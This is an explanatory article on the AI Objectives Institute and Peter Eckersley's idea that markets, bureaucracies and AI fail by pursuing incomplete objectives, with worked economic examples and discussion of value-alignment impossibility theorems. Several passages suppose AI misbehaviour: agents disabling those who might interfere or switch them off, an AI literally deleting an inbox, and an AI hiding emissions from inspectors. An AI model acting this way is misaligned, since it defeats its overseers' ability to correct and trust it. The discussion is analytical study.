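# The AI Objectives Institute: Peter Eckersley's attempt to treat markets, institutions and AI as one problem

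## Peter Eckersley and the founding of the institute

The AI Objectives Institute (AOI) is a small nonprofit research lab that the Australian computer scientist Peter Eckersley co-founded in 2021. Its staff study how large systems such as AI, markets and bureaucracies end up working towards goals that few people would choose, and they build software to help groups work out what they want. Their main product is Talk to the City, an open-source tool that uses AI to turn many people's statements into a report that others can explore.

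The institute attracts more interest than its size would suggest, and much of that is due to Eckersley. He had helped create software that secures a large share of the web, and the institute was the project he left unfinished when he died in September 2022. In the WIRED feature *A privacy hero's final wish*, Greenberg (2023) presented it as Eckersley's way of trying to steer AI toward "human flourishing". The rest of the interest comes from the institute's founding idea that markets, bureaucracies and AI systems can all do harm by pursuing incomplete objectives, and that remedies for one may help with the others. If so, economists and AI researchers have been working on parts of the same problem.

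### From privacy tools to AI

Eckersley grew up in Melbourne and earned a doctorate in computer science and law at the University of Melbourne. His thesis dealt with a problem of market design. Charging for each copy of a digital song shuts out listeners who could be served at almost no cost, but if nobody charges, the musician goes unpaid. Eckersley examined whether other ways of paying authors and artists could work if file sharing were legal.

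When he finished the thesis in 2012, he had spent six years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that defends civil liberties online. He stayed until 2018 and rose to chief computer scientist. In 2007 he and his colleagues ran controlled tests on the network of Comcast, a large American internet provider, and confirmed that the company was interfering with file-sharing traffic by sending forged "reset" packets, short messages that make two computers drop their connection.

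Let's Encrypt, which Eckersley co-founded in 2012 with people from Mozilla and the University of Michigan, had the widest reach of his projects. A website needs a digital certificate before a browser will trust an encrypted connection to it. Site owners used to have to buy these certificates and install them by hand, and many never did. Let's Encrypt issues them free, and a companion program called Certbot fetches and renews them automatically. By September 2022 the service had validated certificates for more than 290 million domains. Privacy Badger, another of his EFF projects, is a browser extension that detects and blocks outside companies that track a user from site to site.

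Both are small tools that changed defaults, so nobody had to persuade users or site owners one at a time. Admirers understandably hoped for something similar from the institute. The comparison is limited, though, because Let's Encrypt had one well-defined job and several strong partners. An engineer can also check in a second whether a certificate is valid, but no such test exists for whether an economy serves the right goals.

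Eckersley was discussing the risks of AI with others by 2013, and his interests had long extended beyond security. FOSS Force (2022) quoted Seth Schoen, a friend who worked with him on Let's Encrypt, on Eckersley's research in economics and moral philosophy. Schoen singled out a demonstration that human values "probably cannot be systematized" in a way that always gives a clear and consistent answer about what is best. The argument drew on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares futures with different numbers of people. Philosophers in that field had proved that several principles, each hard to give up, cannot all hold in one consistent ranking of outcomes. A machine that ranks every outcome by a single fixed score must therefore violate at least one of them. Eckersley suggested building uncertainty into the goals of powerful systems, so that they would treat some moral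 questions as open.

He was also an early member of the effective altruism movement, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In 2009 he was a founding member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, and he later sat on the board of the US branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The effective altruism movement provided much of the early support for research on catastrophic AI risk.

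In September 2018 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies set up to develop good practice in AI, announced Eckersley as its first director of research. The job description covered fairness and inclusiveness as well as safety and robustness, which put him between two groups of researchers who often disagree about priorities. The AI safety community works mainly on severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, while the AI ethics community works mainly on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power.

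Eckersley did both kinds of work at the Partnership, where he stayed until 2020. He worked on a report about the algorithms that American courts use to assess defendants. He also helped create SafeLife, a set of simulated puzzles in which a learning program earns points for a task while researchers measure the damage it does along the way. *About Peter Eckersley*, a short page on his website, also lists a visiting senior fellowship at OpenAI and research on overconfidence in large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text and can read, summarise and write it. Such research examines whether the answers a model gives with 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten.

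### The terms behind the idea

The founding idea borrows two terms from AI research and two from economics.

An *objective function* is the quantity that a system is built, trained or rewarded to increase. Formally, it is a rule that gives every option *x* a number *f(x)*, and the system searches for the option with the highest number. In a car's navigation system, *x* is a route and *f(x)* might be the negative of the travel time, so that the fastest route scores highest. Anything the formula leaves out has no effect on the choice, so the system will send traffic past a primary school if that saves thirty seconds. AI developers use the same method in training, where a program repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve the score.

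*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to get an inbox down to zero by noon. Deleting every message would satisfy the request as worded, but the person wanted the important messages answered and did not think to say so because a human assistant would have known. People can rarely write down everything they care about, and a capable system may find a way to follow their instructions that ignores what they left out.

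Economists have studied a related gap for about a century. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in its price. Suppose a bar earns an extra $300 by staying open until two in the morning, but the noise keeps the neighbours from sleep that they value at $500. The late hours produce an overall loss of $200, but the bar stays open because the $500 doesn't appear in its accounts. The standard remedy is to charge the bar $500 a night, so that the owner has to take the neighbours' loss into account. Externalities can also be benefits. When a site owner encrypts a website, visitors gain much of the protection, which may be one reason so few owners paid for certificates before Let's Encrypt made them free.

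*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people or machines are rewarded for changing it. Suppose the council cannot observe lost sleep, so it charges the bar according to a noise meter at the front door. The owner moves the loudspeakers to the back garden, which lowers the reading and the bill, but the neighbours lose as much sleep as before.

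Eckersley combined these terms when he explained the institute in an online exchange with a critic. He wrote that some bad market outcomes can be seen as "missing components of the objective function" that markets are optimising. He added that taxes, regulations and product labels can themselves backfire through Goodhart's law, and called those failures "deeply analogous to AI safety failures". The neighbours' $500 is an example of a missing component, and the noise meter is an example of Goodhart's law.

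### From an idea to an organisation

The idea for the institute dates from 2020, the year Eckersley left the Partnership on AI. He launched it in 2021 with Brittney Gallagher as co-founder and took the title of chief scientist. The institute later named only Eckersley as founder in its publicity, but he called himself "a co-founder" of a new nonprofit "to work on artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism".

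That phrase caused some trouble among people in the AI safety community who had seen the founders' website and a recording of their kick-off call. One viewer of the call wondered whether solutions to the alignment problem might come to resemble a well-regulated competitive market, and asked researchers how promising they found the approach. Others suspected a political programme. Eckersley conceded that the first public statements had probably emphasised market failures too much, but wrote that these failures didn't mean anyone should dismantle capitalism. He wanted an "algorithmic approach to whether and how to add those missing incentives", and said the institute's goal was to reduce the rates of both market failure and regulatory failure.

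He also said that the institute was trying to avoid strong views on which economic goals a society should pursue, but that it might carefully take positions on how a society should choose them. Talk to the City, a later tool for finding out what a group of people think, deals with how goals are chosen.

The most certain dates from the institute's first year concern its funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a philanthropic fund active in AI safety, ran a grant round in the second half of 2021. Its *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) set a deadline of 23 August and required applicants to have charity status or a host that had it. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $485,000 for the general support of the AI Objectives Institute from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work.

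This was a large sum for a group in its first year. In the same round, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research organisation, received a recommendation of $591,000, and AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers, received one of $130,000. The institute's recommendation is limited evidence of agreement among experts. Six recommenders each estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and the funders then decided how far to defer to each recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explained that this system tends to favour grants that at least one recommender is excited to make, even if others are not, so the list does not represent the group's average opinion. The fund also cautioned that some grants might not be made for practical reasons.

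The money was to go through the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. That suggests the new institute had no charity status of its own in 2021. According to *Ai Objectives Institute*, a listing on the donation site Every.org, the institute received nonprofit status in 2024.

By the summer of 2022, the institute had at least two founders, a public argument, a legal home and the prospect of enough money to employ a few people, but its research was at a much earlier stage. In *Peter Eckersley 1979-2022*, a page of tributes, one acquaintance remembered meeting Eckersley at an effective altruism conference in late July and discussing "active/potential projects". The institute appears not to have finished any tool or research paper in his lifetime. The whitepaper that set out its research agenda came out in February 2023, five months after he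 died.

The projects the institute later promoted also reached the public after his death, and some were still plans then. In a post introducing its research to the effective altruism community, the institute described Talk to the City as an LLM interface for analysing detailed questionnaire answers, and proposed to test it first in small, bounded experiments. The same post announced a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, a design in which separate human and AI components each handle part of a problem under human oversight. The staff used the future tense to describe what the prototype would demonstrate.

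## The claim that markets, bureaucracies and AI fail in the same way

Eckersley stated the founding idea most directly in two comments on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Zvi had complained in *Zvi's thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* that the institute had a political agenda. Eckersley replied that some bad market outcomes come from terms missing from the objective function, and that attempts to add those terms can go wrong through Goodhart's law.

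In a market, producers respond to what buyers will pay and to what materials and labour cost. Their combined adjustments push the economy towards outcomes that do well by those two measures. A river fit to swim in usually has no price, so a factory owner earns nothing by keeping it clean.

Eckersley counted taxes, regulation, product labels, subsidies and ESG objectives (the environmental, social and governance targets that some companies adopt) among the interventions that can backfire. The targets a bureaucracy sets for its own services can backfire too. Suppose a health ministry judges emergency departments by how many patients see a doctor within four hours of entering the building. Managers can meet the target by keeping patients outside in ambulances. The target is an objective function with a gap in it, which managers can exploit much as a game-playing program exploits a bug in the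 scoring.

The comparison requires only that many people, or many small computations, keep adjusting what they do to raise some quantity that leaves out part of what matters. It doesn't require a market or a ministry to have a mind. Economists know a version of this problem from contracts. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that a designer cannot write a reward that covers every situation an AI system will meet, just as an employer cannot write a contract that covers every contingency.

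### A tax that helps and a tax that harms

A small model shows both kinds of failure. Suppose a factory's owner gains 20*q* − *q*² from producing *q* units, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Each unit also causes 8 in damage to people downstream.

With no tax, the owner expands until another unit adds nothing to the gain, at *q* = 10. The factory gains 100 and the neighbours lose 80, so society is better off by 20.

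Now the government charges a tax of 8 per unit. The owner keeps 20*q* − *q*² − 8*q*, which is highest at *q* = 6. The gain before tax falls to 84, but the damage falls to 48, which leaves a net value of 36. The tax only moves money from the owner to the government, so it doesn't change the total. No other output does better, because the owner now maximises the same formula that a planner would use for society as a whole.

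The result changes if the owner can hide emissions from the inspectors at a cost of 3 per unit, perhaps by piping the waste to an unmonitored stretch of river. Hiding is cheaper than paying the tax of 8, so the owner hides everything and chooses output as if the tax were 3.

| | Output | Factory's gain before tax | Damage | Cost of hiding | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
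| Tax of 8 | 6 | 84 | 48 | 0 | 36 |
| Tax of 8, emissions hidden | 8.5 | 97.75 | 68 | 25.5 | 4.25 |

The government set the right rate, and society still ended up worse off than with no tax. Output fell from 10 to 8.5, but the owner spent 25.5 on pipes that benefit nobody. Stricter inspection may not help. If it raises the cost of hiding from 3 to 7, the owner still hides and wastes more money, and the net value drops to −9.75. The owner pays the tax only when hiding costs more than 8, and the net value then jumps to 36.

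The bad result depends on the hiding being wasteful. If the 3 per unit were a bribe to an inspector, it would be a transfer like the tax, and the net value would be 29.75, which is better than with no tax. So whether a tax that can be evaded is worth having depends on how it is evaded. Eckersley wanted a method for deciding whether to add an incentive as well as how to add it, and the model shows why the first decision is necessary.

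The numbers would be the same if an AI system replaced the owner. If the shareholders told it to maximise profit, it would produce 10 units when there was no tax, and it would lay the pipes unless its instructions ruled them out. It would be doing what its operators asked. *Aligned with whom?*, a summary of research on the goals of AI systems, calls this direct alignment and distinguishes it from social alignment, which also considers the externalities that a system imposes on others. Better engineering can make the system more obedient to the shareholders, but protecting the people downstream requires changing what the shareholders want or what they may ask for.

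### The same goal with different expectations

Eckersley thought that left and right disagree over economic policy partly because they hold different Bayesian priors, meaning the probabilities people assign before looking at the evidence in a particular case. In his account, when something goes wrong, people on the left are more inclined to think that a market failed to optimise for the right outcome, and people on the right that a bureaucracy intervened in people's lives or in a market and did harm, by accident or on purpose.

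In the factory example, suppose nobody knows in advance whether the owner will be able to hide the emissions. A voter who puts the chance of hiding them at 20 per cent expects the tax to produce a value of 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 4.25, or 29.65, and supports it, since doing nothing yields 20. A voter who puts the chance at 80 per cent expects 10.6 and opposes it. Both voters want the same thing, and each would change sides if their estimate crossed about 50 per cent.

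If much political disagreement has this form, evidence could settle some of it. A research group could help both voters by finding out how often taxes leak and designing some that leak less. On this account, it makes sense for the institute to try to reduce market failures and regulatory failures together, because reducing either makes it safer to act against the other.

Eckersley offered no survey or voting data to support the account, and he claimed only that priors explain part of the disagreement. He acknowledged that people also differ over which goals to pursue. The factory example involves that kind of dispute too, because the total of 36 leaves out who gets the money and who lives beside the river. Two voters with identical estimates might still disagree if one of them owned the factory.

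### Goals that do not fit on one scale

The tax worked because somebody could value the damage at 8, in the same units as the factory's gains. Two years before he launched the institute, Eckersley argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that for some decisions no such common scale can be right. He meant decisions about people's lives, such as those made by autonomous weapons or by software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests. He included any "rigidly rule-based bureaucracy" that makes such decisions, so he was already treating officials and machines as facing the same problem.

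Public agencies use common scales for these purposes. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses the "value of a statistical life", which it derives from what people will pay to avoid a risk. If people would pay $100 each to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, the implied value of a life is $10 million. Britain's National Health Service gives a set value to each year of life a treatment is expected to add, weighted by quality of life. In Eckersley's view, the impossibility theorems of population ethics apply to both measures and to any AI system that uses them.

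He passed over the best-known result of this type, the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can combine people's rankings in a fully satisfactory way. Arrow's theorem depends on conditions that may not bind an AI system, including the assumption that nobody can compare one person's preferences with another's. The results that worried Eckersley came from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest of them goes round in a circle, and some made-up welfare scores make it easier to follow:

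1. Start with a group of people who all have excellent lives, at a welfare of 100. Raise them to 101 and add a very large number of people at 1, whose lives are just worth living. Nobody has lost anything, so this world is no worse than the first.
2. Share the welfare out so that everyone has 2. If the added group is large enough, the gain in equality makes this at least as good as the world before.
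3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is plainly better.
4. Compare the result with the original group. Most people think that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are just worth living. So the group at 100 is at least as good as the crowd at 3.

The crowd at 3 is therefore better than the original group, but the original group is also at least as good as the crowd, so no ranking can satisfy both claims.

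Eckersley considered several ways to avoid the problem. In response to the objection that present systems make only small decisions, he argued that the same conflicts already arise in the daily work of bureaucracies, and that a chain of small decisions can have large consequences. Having a system learn its goals from human feedback instead of a formula doesn't help if it still learns a complete ranking, because people who compare the worlds two at a time will produce the same circular preferences.

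Another option is to set an exchange rate between the competing goals, such as total wellbeing and average wellbeing. Eckersley objected that a rate that looks sensible for today's population could stop working if technology allowed a far larger one, because the total would then outweigh the average. Finally, a designer could reject one step of the argument. Some philosophers accept what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people there is a much larger one that is better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. But with so little agreement about which principle to give up, Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build one person's choice into a powerful system.

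Eckersley preferred to let the system be unsure, and he worked out two ways to do this. One is a *partial order*, in which the system may prefer one outcome, judge the two equal, or treat them as incomparable. He proved that at least two steps of the circle have to be uncertain. If only the fourth is left open, the first three already imply that the crowd at 3 is better than the original group, which settles the fourth comparison.

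The other way is to attach probabilities, such as a 70 per cent probability that outcome *a* is better than outcome *b*. Eckersley proved that in a circle of *n* steps, at least one step must have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being wrong. Every complete ranking breaks at least one step, so the probabilities of breaking each step must add up to at least 1, and they cannot all be smaller than 1/*n*. To be consistent, a system must therefore give at least one of the principles in the four-step circle above at least a 25 per cent chance of failing.

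A system in this state still has to decide what to do. With a partial order, it can take no action, ask a person, choose at random or look for an option that is clearly better, but Eckersley admitted that none of these is ideal. Probabilities give the system more information. He suggested that it might take the action most likely to be best if that action's probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, it would act if the top two probabilities were 60 and 30 percent, and ask if they were 45 and 40 percent.

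The uncertainty has to remain when the system makes its choice. If a designer assigns probabilities to several ethical theories and has the system maximise their weighted average score, the system still has a single fixed objective function. Eckersley listed such weighted "parliaments" of theories among the approaches that do not escape the impossibility results.

The paper ends with two conjectures about power. AI safety researchers worry about *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as disabling anybody who might interfere. Eckersley believed that this tendency comes from moral certainty. His "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents with objectives that are open-ended and certain will try to disempower others in all or almost all cases. His "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" is that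 agents with uncertain objectives will leave others alone unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He cited human politics as support, since totalitarian movements have often justified themselves by claiming to know what is right.

These claims are much weaker than the theorems. Eckersley did not prove them, and the exception in the second may be large. People who can switch a machine off threaten nearly every objective it might turn out to have, so a machine unsure of its objective could still have a reason to stop them. He did prove a limit on how confident a consistent system can be, and that limit holds whether or not doubt makes a system safe.

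The 2019 paper also complicates his later talk of missing terms. If the factory's pollution only kills fish that people would have sold, a government can add the loss to the tax and the owner will respond. If the pollution shortens some lives and the factory's wages lengthen others, the theorems suggest that no tax rate will be right in every case. Adding terms fixes an objective function only when people agree on how to trade one term against another. Where they don't agree, someone has to keep asking them. This may help explain why a group that began with objective functions went on to build tools for deliberation, structured discussion in which people give reasons before a group decides.

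### The whitepaper and the study of markets as learners

*A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*, a whitepaper from February 2023, sets out the institute's programme. In a post for the effective altruism community, the AI Objectives Institute justified the comparison by saying that solutions to problems in technical systems may carry over to social systems, and vice versa. The staff expected AI to make this more pressing, because organisations will hand it decisions that only people used to make. A flaw in the software's goals then also becomes a flaw in the goals of the ministry or bank that uses it.

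This turns the founding idea from an analogy into a forecast, which has a practical use even for someone who finds the analogy loose. The institute tied it to *differential technological development*, the strategy of influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The staff planned to model the choice as a repeated game. In each round, a civilisation uses some of its capabilities, which strengthens or weakens its ability to govern itself in the next. For instance, a society that automates its news before it can check what is true will be in a worse position to decide what to automate next.

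The institute was prototyping the Open Agency Architecture, a modular design meant to serve both AI and institutions. In *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, Turan, Collins and colleagues presented it as a proposal for AI alignment. They planned to start with small applications in particular fields. Institutions could use these for their own decisions in the near term, and the resulting feedback would help improve the larger design.

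A project called Markets as Learning Optimizers compared how optimisation works in AI and in social systems, and looked at how studying each might help align the other. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, lists the institute among a small set of groups and individuals who treat markets and cultures as things to align, and estimates that the whole area has the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers.

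At its technical core, the analogy compares prices to the signals that train a neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI. A neural network passes data through many layers of simple calculations to produce a result. A training program scores that result, then works backwards to compute how much the score would change if each number along the way rose slightly. This quantity is called the *gradient*, and the backward calculation is called *backpropagation*. *A market is a neural network* similarly describes an economy as a network of firms producing goods and services.

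Suppose a customer will pay $4 for one more loaf of bread. If an extra kilo of flour lets the baker make 1.5 more loaves, the flour is worth $6 to the baker. If an extra kilo of wheat gives the miller 0.75 kilos of flour, the wheat is worth $4.50 to the miller. The price of wheat therefore reflects how much the customer wants bread, even though the farmer never meets the customer. Each input's price is the price of its product multiplied by how much more of the product an extra unit of the input yields, and backpropagation performs the same multiplication.

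The LessWrong post *price recursion is the rational theory of reward* gives a proof of the resemblance for a simplified economy, in which goods pass along a single chain of firms to one consumer. In that economy, the prices that reflect each good's contribution to the consumer's welfare equal the gradients in a matching neural network. If every firm then adjusts its methods to raise its own profit at those prices, the firms make the same adjustments as the training program would. The post names Aanjaneya Kumar and Anders Sandberg of the institute among those who had noticed the resemblance.

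This gives "missing components of the objective function" an exact meaning. Suppose the mill also fills a stream with dust. No customer pays for a clean stream, so no price gives the miller a reason to stop. In the same way, training doesn't push a neural network to improve at something its developers left out of the score. A tax on dust adds the missing gradient by hand.

The proof covers an idealised market. The model starts from a single total of consumers' welfare and derives how prices would serve it, so it cannot show that real markets serve any such total. It gives all consumers equal weight, whereas in a real market people's wants count only as far as they can pay. The post also assumes a particular rule for how traders adjust over time and does not derive it from their separate interests.

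Researchers have shown that some narrower markets have an overall objective. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as an estimate of the event's probability. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) shows that a market of this kind has an objective as a whole, although each trader pursues a private one. It also shows that, under mild conditions, trading solves the standard machine-learning problem of finding the probabilities that best describe a set of data.

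*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) deals with who chooses the objective. Traders choose their own orders, but the market's designer chooses the rules that govern everyone's orders. The paper proposes treating the choice of rules as a separate learning problem, in which the designer looks for the rules that do best on a declared goal, such as the accuracy of prices minus the cost of running the market. Contract terms, exposure limits and the right to dispute a result stay fixed, and no participant may end up below a reference level, such as their outcome in the existing market. This last condition prevents the designer from improving accuracy by pushing some participants below that level, so it protects them from an omission of the kind Eckersley described.

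Unlike a prediction market, a national economy has no single operator who can write such rules down. Eckersley's critics on LessWrong objected that an ordinary market has no place in its "source code" where anyone could set an objective function.

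## Objections to the claim about markets

A commenter raised the "source code" objection because they couldn't see how a market could have an objective function. They saw a market as just people pursuing their own interests through voluntary trades, and argued that since no designer gave it a goal, its bad outcomes cannot come from a designer's mistake. The commenter blamed those outcomes on "game theoretic dynamics" that can stop self-interested people from reaching Pareto efficiency, the state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

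The commenter asked for an explanation and a comparison with the large economic literature on market and government failure. Eckersley seems never to have replied on LessWrong, where his profile shows only two comments, neither of which answers the questions. Economists had been working on the problem for decades, and their results give some support to each side.

### Whether a market maximises anything

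In 1960 the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi proved that a competitive market can behave as though it had an objective function. Suppose an economy has *n* people. Write *xᵢ* for the goods that person *i* ends up with and *uᵢ(xᵢ)* for that person's *utility*, a number that measures how well those goods satisfy their wants. Under Negishi's conditions, trade leads to an outcome that maximises

*W* = *α₁u₁(x₁)* + *α₂u₂(x₂)* + … + *αₙuₙ(xₙ)*

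out of everything the economy could produce and share out. Each person's weight *αᵢ* equals 1/*λᵢ*, where *λᵢ* is the extra utility that the person would get from one more dollar. If two people have the same tastes, the richer one gets less from another dollar and so has the larger weight.

The weights follow from how people shop. A shopper gains by moving money between goods until the last dollar spent on each brings the same utility, *λᵢ*. One more loaf of bread would then add *λᵢ* times its price to the shopper's utility. Multiplying that gain by the weight, 1/*λᵢ*, leaves the price, which is the same for everyone. A planner therefore couldn't increase *W* by taking a loaf from one person and giving it to another.

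Suppose Ann owns 12 loaves and 4 blankets, and Ben owns 4 blankets. Both have the utility function ln(loaves) + ln(blankets), and each stands for a large group of similar people, so neither can haggle over the price. A blanket will trade for 1.5 loaves, which makes Ann's goods worth 18 loaves and Ben's 6. Ann trades 3 loaves for 2 blankets, leaving her with 9 loaves and 6 blankets, and Ben with 3 loaves and 2 blankets. A planner who gave Ann's utility three times the weight of Ben's would choose this division, while one who weighted them equally would give each of them 6 loaves and 4 blankets.

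It can make sense to say that a market has an objective, but the critic is right that nobody chose it. Nobody can work out each person's weight in that objective without knowing the prices. Suppose a cold winter makes Ann and Ben care twice as much about blankets as about bread. Ben's blankets become more valuable, and Ann's weight falls from three times Ben's to twice Ben's. By contrast, the developers of an AI system decide what to reward before they train it.

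A government can still change the market's weights indirectly. In the original example, if it moves 6 of Ann's loaves to Ben before trading starts, the two have equal wealth and equal weights. The law on property, inheritance, contracts and tax is therefore the closest thing a market has to source code. Legislators and judges often change that law, though they rarely think of this as setting weights.

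Eckersley's claim that markets are "systematically optimizing" goes beyond what Negishi proved. Negishi's theorem assumes that everyone takes prices as given, that firms have no economies of scale, and that there is a market for everything people care about. It also assumes there are no externalities, so it doesn't cover polluted rivers, the kind of case that concerned Eckersley most. The theorem describes a market in equilibrium but doesn't show that trade will lead there. In 1960 the American economist Herbert Scarf described an economy of three goods in which prices rise when demand exceeds supply and fall when supply exceeds demand, as textbooks assume, but circle forever without settling.

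Game theorists have a more exact test, and it can handle externalities. In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied *potential games*. In such a game, when one player alone changes strategy, the change in that player's payoff exactly equals the change in a single function, which is the same for every player. The players behave as though they were all trying to increase that function, although each cares only about their own payoff.

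Two boats fish the same lake for *a* and *b* hours a day. The fish become scarcer the longer the boats fish, so an hour's catch is worth 12 − *a* − *b*. The first captain earns *a*(12 − *a* − *b*) and the second earns *b*(12 − *a* − *b*). If each does the best they can given what the other does, both fish for 4 hours and earn 16. They would earn 18 each if both stopped after 3 hours, but a captain who expected the other to stop after 3 would fish for 4.5 hours and earn 20.25.

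This fits the critic's description, since both captains act freely and both end up worse off than they could be. It also fits Eckersley's. The lake has a potential equal to the captains' joint earnings plus *ab*. Each boat reduces the other's catch by *ab*, so the total harm is 2*ab*, and the captains behave as though they were maximising their joint earnings with half of that harm left out. That half, *ab*, is the missing component. A charge of 3 an hour, which is what an hour of fishing costs the other captain when both fish for 3 hours, would bring them back to 3 hours each.

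Other rivalries have no potential. Suppose a fashion house wants its coats to look different from an imitator's, and the imitator wants them to look the same. If both sell red, the fashion house switches to blue and the imitator follows, then the fashion house returns to red and the imitator follows again. Each switch benefits the firm that makes it, so a potential would have to rise four times and end at its starting value, which is impossible. The switching may be wasteful, but a term missing from the firms' shared objective can't explain the waste, because the firms have no shared objective.

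The dispute therefore has no general answer, but economists could settle it for a particular market. In the lake example, they would estimate how much an extra hour by the second boat changes what the first captain gains from an extra hour, and vice versa. Both effects are −1 there. A market has a potential of this kind if the two effects are equal for every pair of players and at every level of activity.

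### Repairing one fault at a time

The commenter also pointed to the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. They showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting the others is no longer generally desirable. Two faults may partly cancel each other out, so repairing only one can do harm.

A polluting monopoly is the usual example. Suppose buyers will take *q* units at a price of 20 − *q*, and each unit costs 2 to make and does 6 in damage to people nearby. The net value to society is the units' value to buyers minus the production cost and the damage. This equals 12*q* − *q*²/2, which is highest at *q* = 12.

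| | Output | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 9 | 67.5 |
| Monopoly, pollution tax of 6 | 6 | 54 |
| Competition, no tax | 18 | 54 |
| Competition, pollution tax of 6 | 12 | 72 |

A monopolist holds back output to keep the price up, which also reduces pollution. If the environment ministry taxes the pollution at exactly the right rate, society loses 13.5. If the competition authority breaks up the monopoly instead, society loses the same amount. These two policies bring an improvement only when combined. If the monopoly has to stay, the best the ministry can do is pay the polluter a subsidy of 6 a unit, which raises output to 12 but would be hard to defend to the people living nearby.

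This is a more awkward problem for the institute than the example in its own account of regulatory failure, where the owner evades a pollution tax. Here the monopolist pays an accurate tax in full and the policy still does harm, so better enforcement wouldn't help. Anyone who adds missing terms one at a time can make things worse at every step except the last.

The theory doesn't undermine the analogy with AI, however, because software can have the same problem. Suppose a clinic's scheduling program allows 10 minutes for appointments that take 15, and makes no allowance for the third of patients who don't turn up. The program books six patients an hour, four arrive, and the doctor is busy for the full hour. If an engineer corrects only the appointment length, the program books four patients an hour and the doctor is idle for a third of the day.

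Eckersley had also allowed for this problem when he spoke of "whether and how" to add missing incentives. But deciding whether to add them requires a lot of information. In the monopoly example, the ministry needs to know the demand, the costs, the damage and the level of competition, and a real economy has thousands of connected markets. An "algorithmic approach" would have to estimate most of these quantities, or find cases in which the answer doesn't depend on them.

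The institute and economists using standard methods could each predict the effects of the same new taxes, subsidies and labelling rules, which would be a fair test of what the institute's approach adds. If its forecasts were no better, its talk of objective functions would be a restatement of the theory of externalities that the British economist Arthur Pigou set out in 1920. The restatement could still help bring computer scientists into the subject, but governments wouldn't learn anything new from it.

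### What carries over to AI

Some AI safety researchers raised a different objection, that people who build AI might have little to learn from markets even if markets do optimise something. Issue 160 of the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest that Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote in a personal capacity, summarised the institute's launch announcement and described three uses for comparing capitalism with AI. Researchers could look for predicted AI problems that capitalism already has, use ideas from AI safety to improve capitalism, and use lessons from capitalism to build safer AI. In the comments, a reader asked about the approach.

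One objection came from a viewer of the institute's kick-off call, who was "generally skeptical" of the approach to AI alignment because it would restrict researchers to methods that also work within capitalism. Anyone who intervenes in an economy can observe people's behaviour but cannot read their thinking. AI researchers, by contrast, can try to work out what algorithm a model is running by inspecting its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

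They can also copy a model, for example to check whether it uses a concept consistently. As the reply pointed out, nobody can put a person in exactly the same situation twice. A firm that wants to know whether a purchasing manager would take a bribe can stage an offer once, but after that the manager will be on guard. The developers of an AI purchasing agent can make the offer to a thousand identical copies, changing one detail each time, and no copy will be affected by the offers made to the others.

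That is a good reason not to use only the tools that work on people, but Eckersley doesn't ask AI researchers to give up any others in his comments on LessWrong. The advantage was also partly a hope when the reply appeared. The same issue of the newsletter summarised an interview with Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. According to the summary, a single unit in a network can encode several features at once, which could be a serious obstacle to understanding the whole network.

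Not everyone who uses an AI system can inspect its inner workings, either. A hospital that rents a model from a technology company sees the model's answers but usually not its weights, which puts it in much the same position as an employer with a new member of staff. It can check results, write penalties into the contract and keep some decisions for its own doctors. Economists know a great deal about arrangements like these. Copying a model also has a drawback, because a thousand copies may all make the same mistake, whereas the different mistakes of a thousand clerks tend to even out.

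The writer of the reply named one earlier work on the subject but doubted that the two were closely related. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, proposed that AI researchers should learn from economists and lawyers who study contracts. An *incomplete contract* doesn't settle what each side must do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything, writing down what they can foresee takes time, and a court may be unable to check what happened.

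Economists call the person who wants something done the *principal* and the person who does it the *agent*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield emphasised that misalignment between the two is a core concern of economics. An AI developer is in the principal's position, and the reward the developer writes is a contract with gaps.

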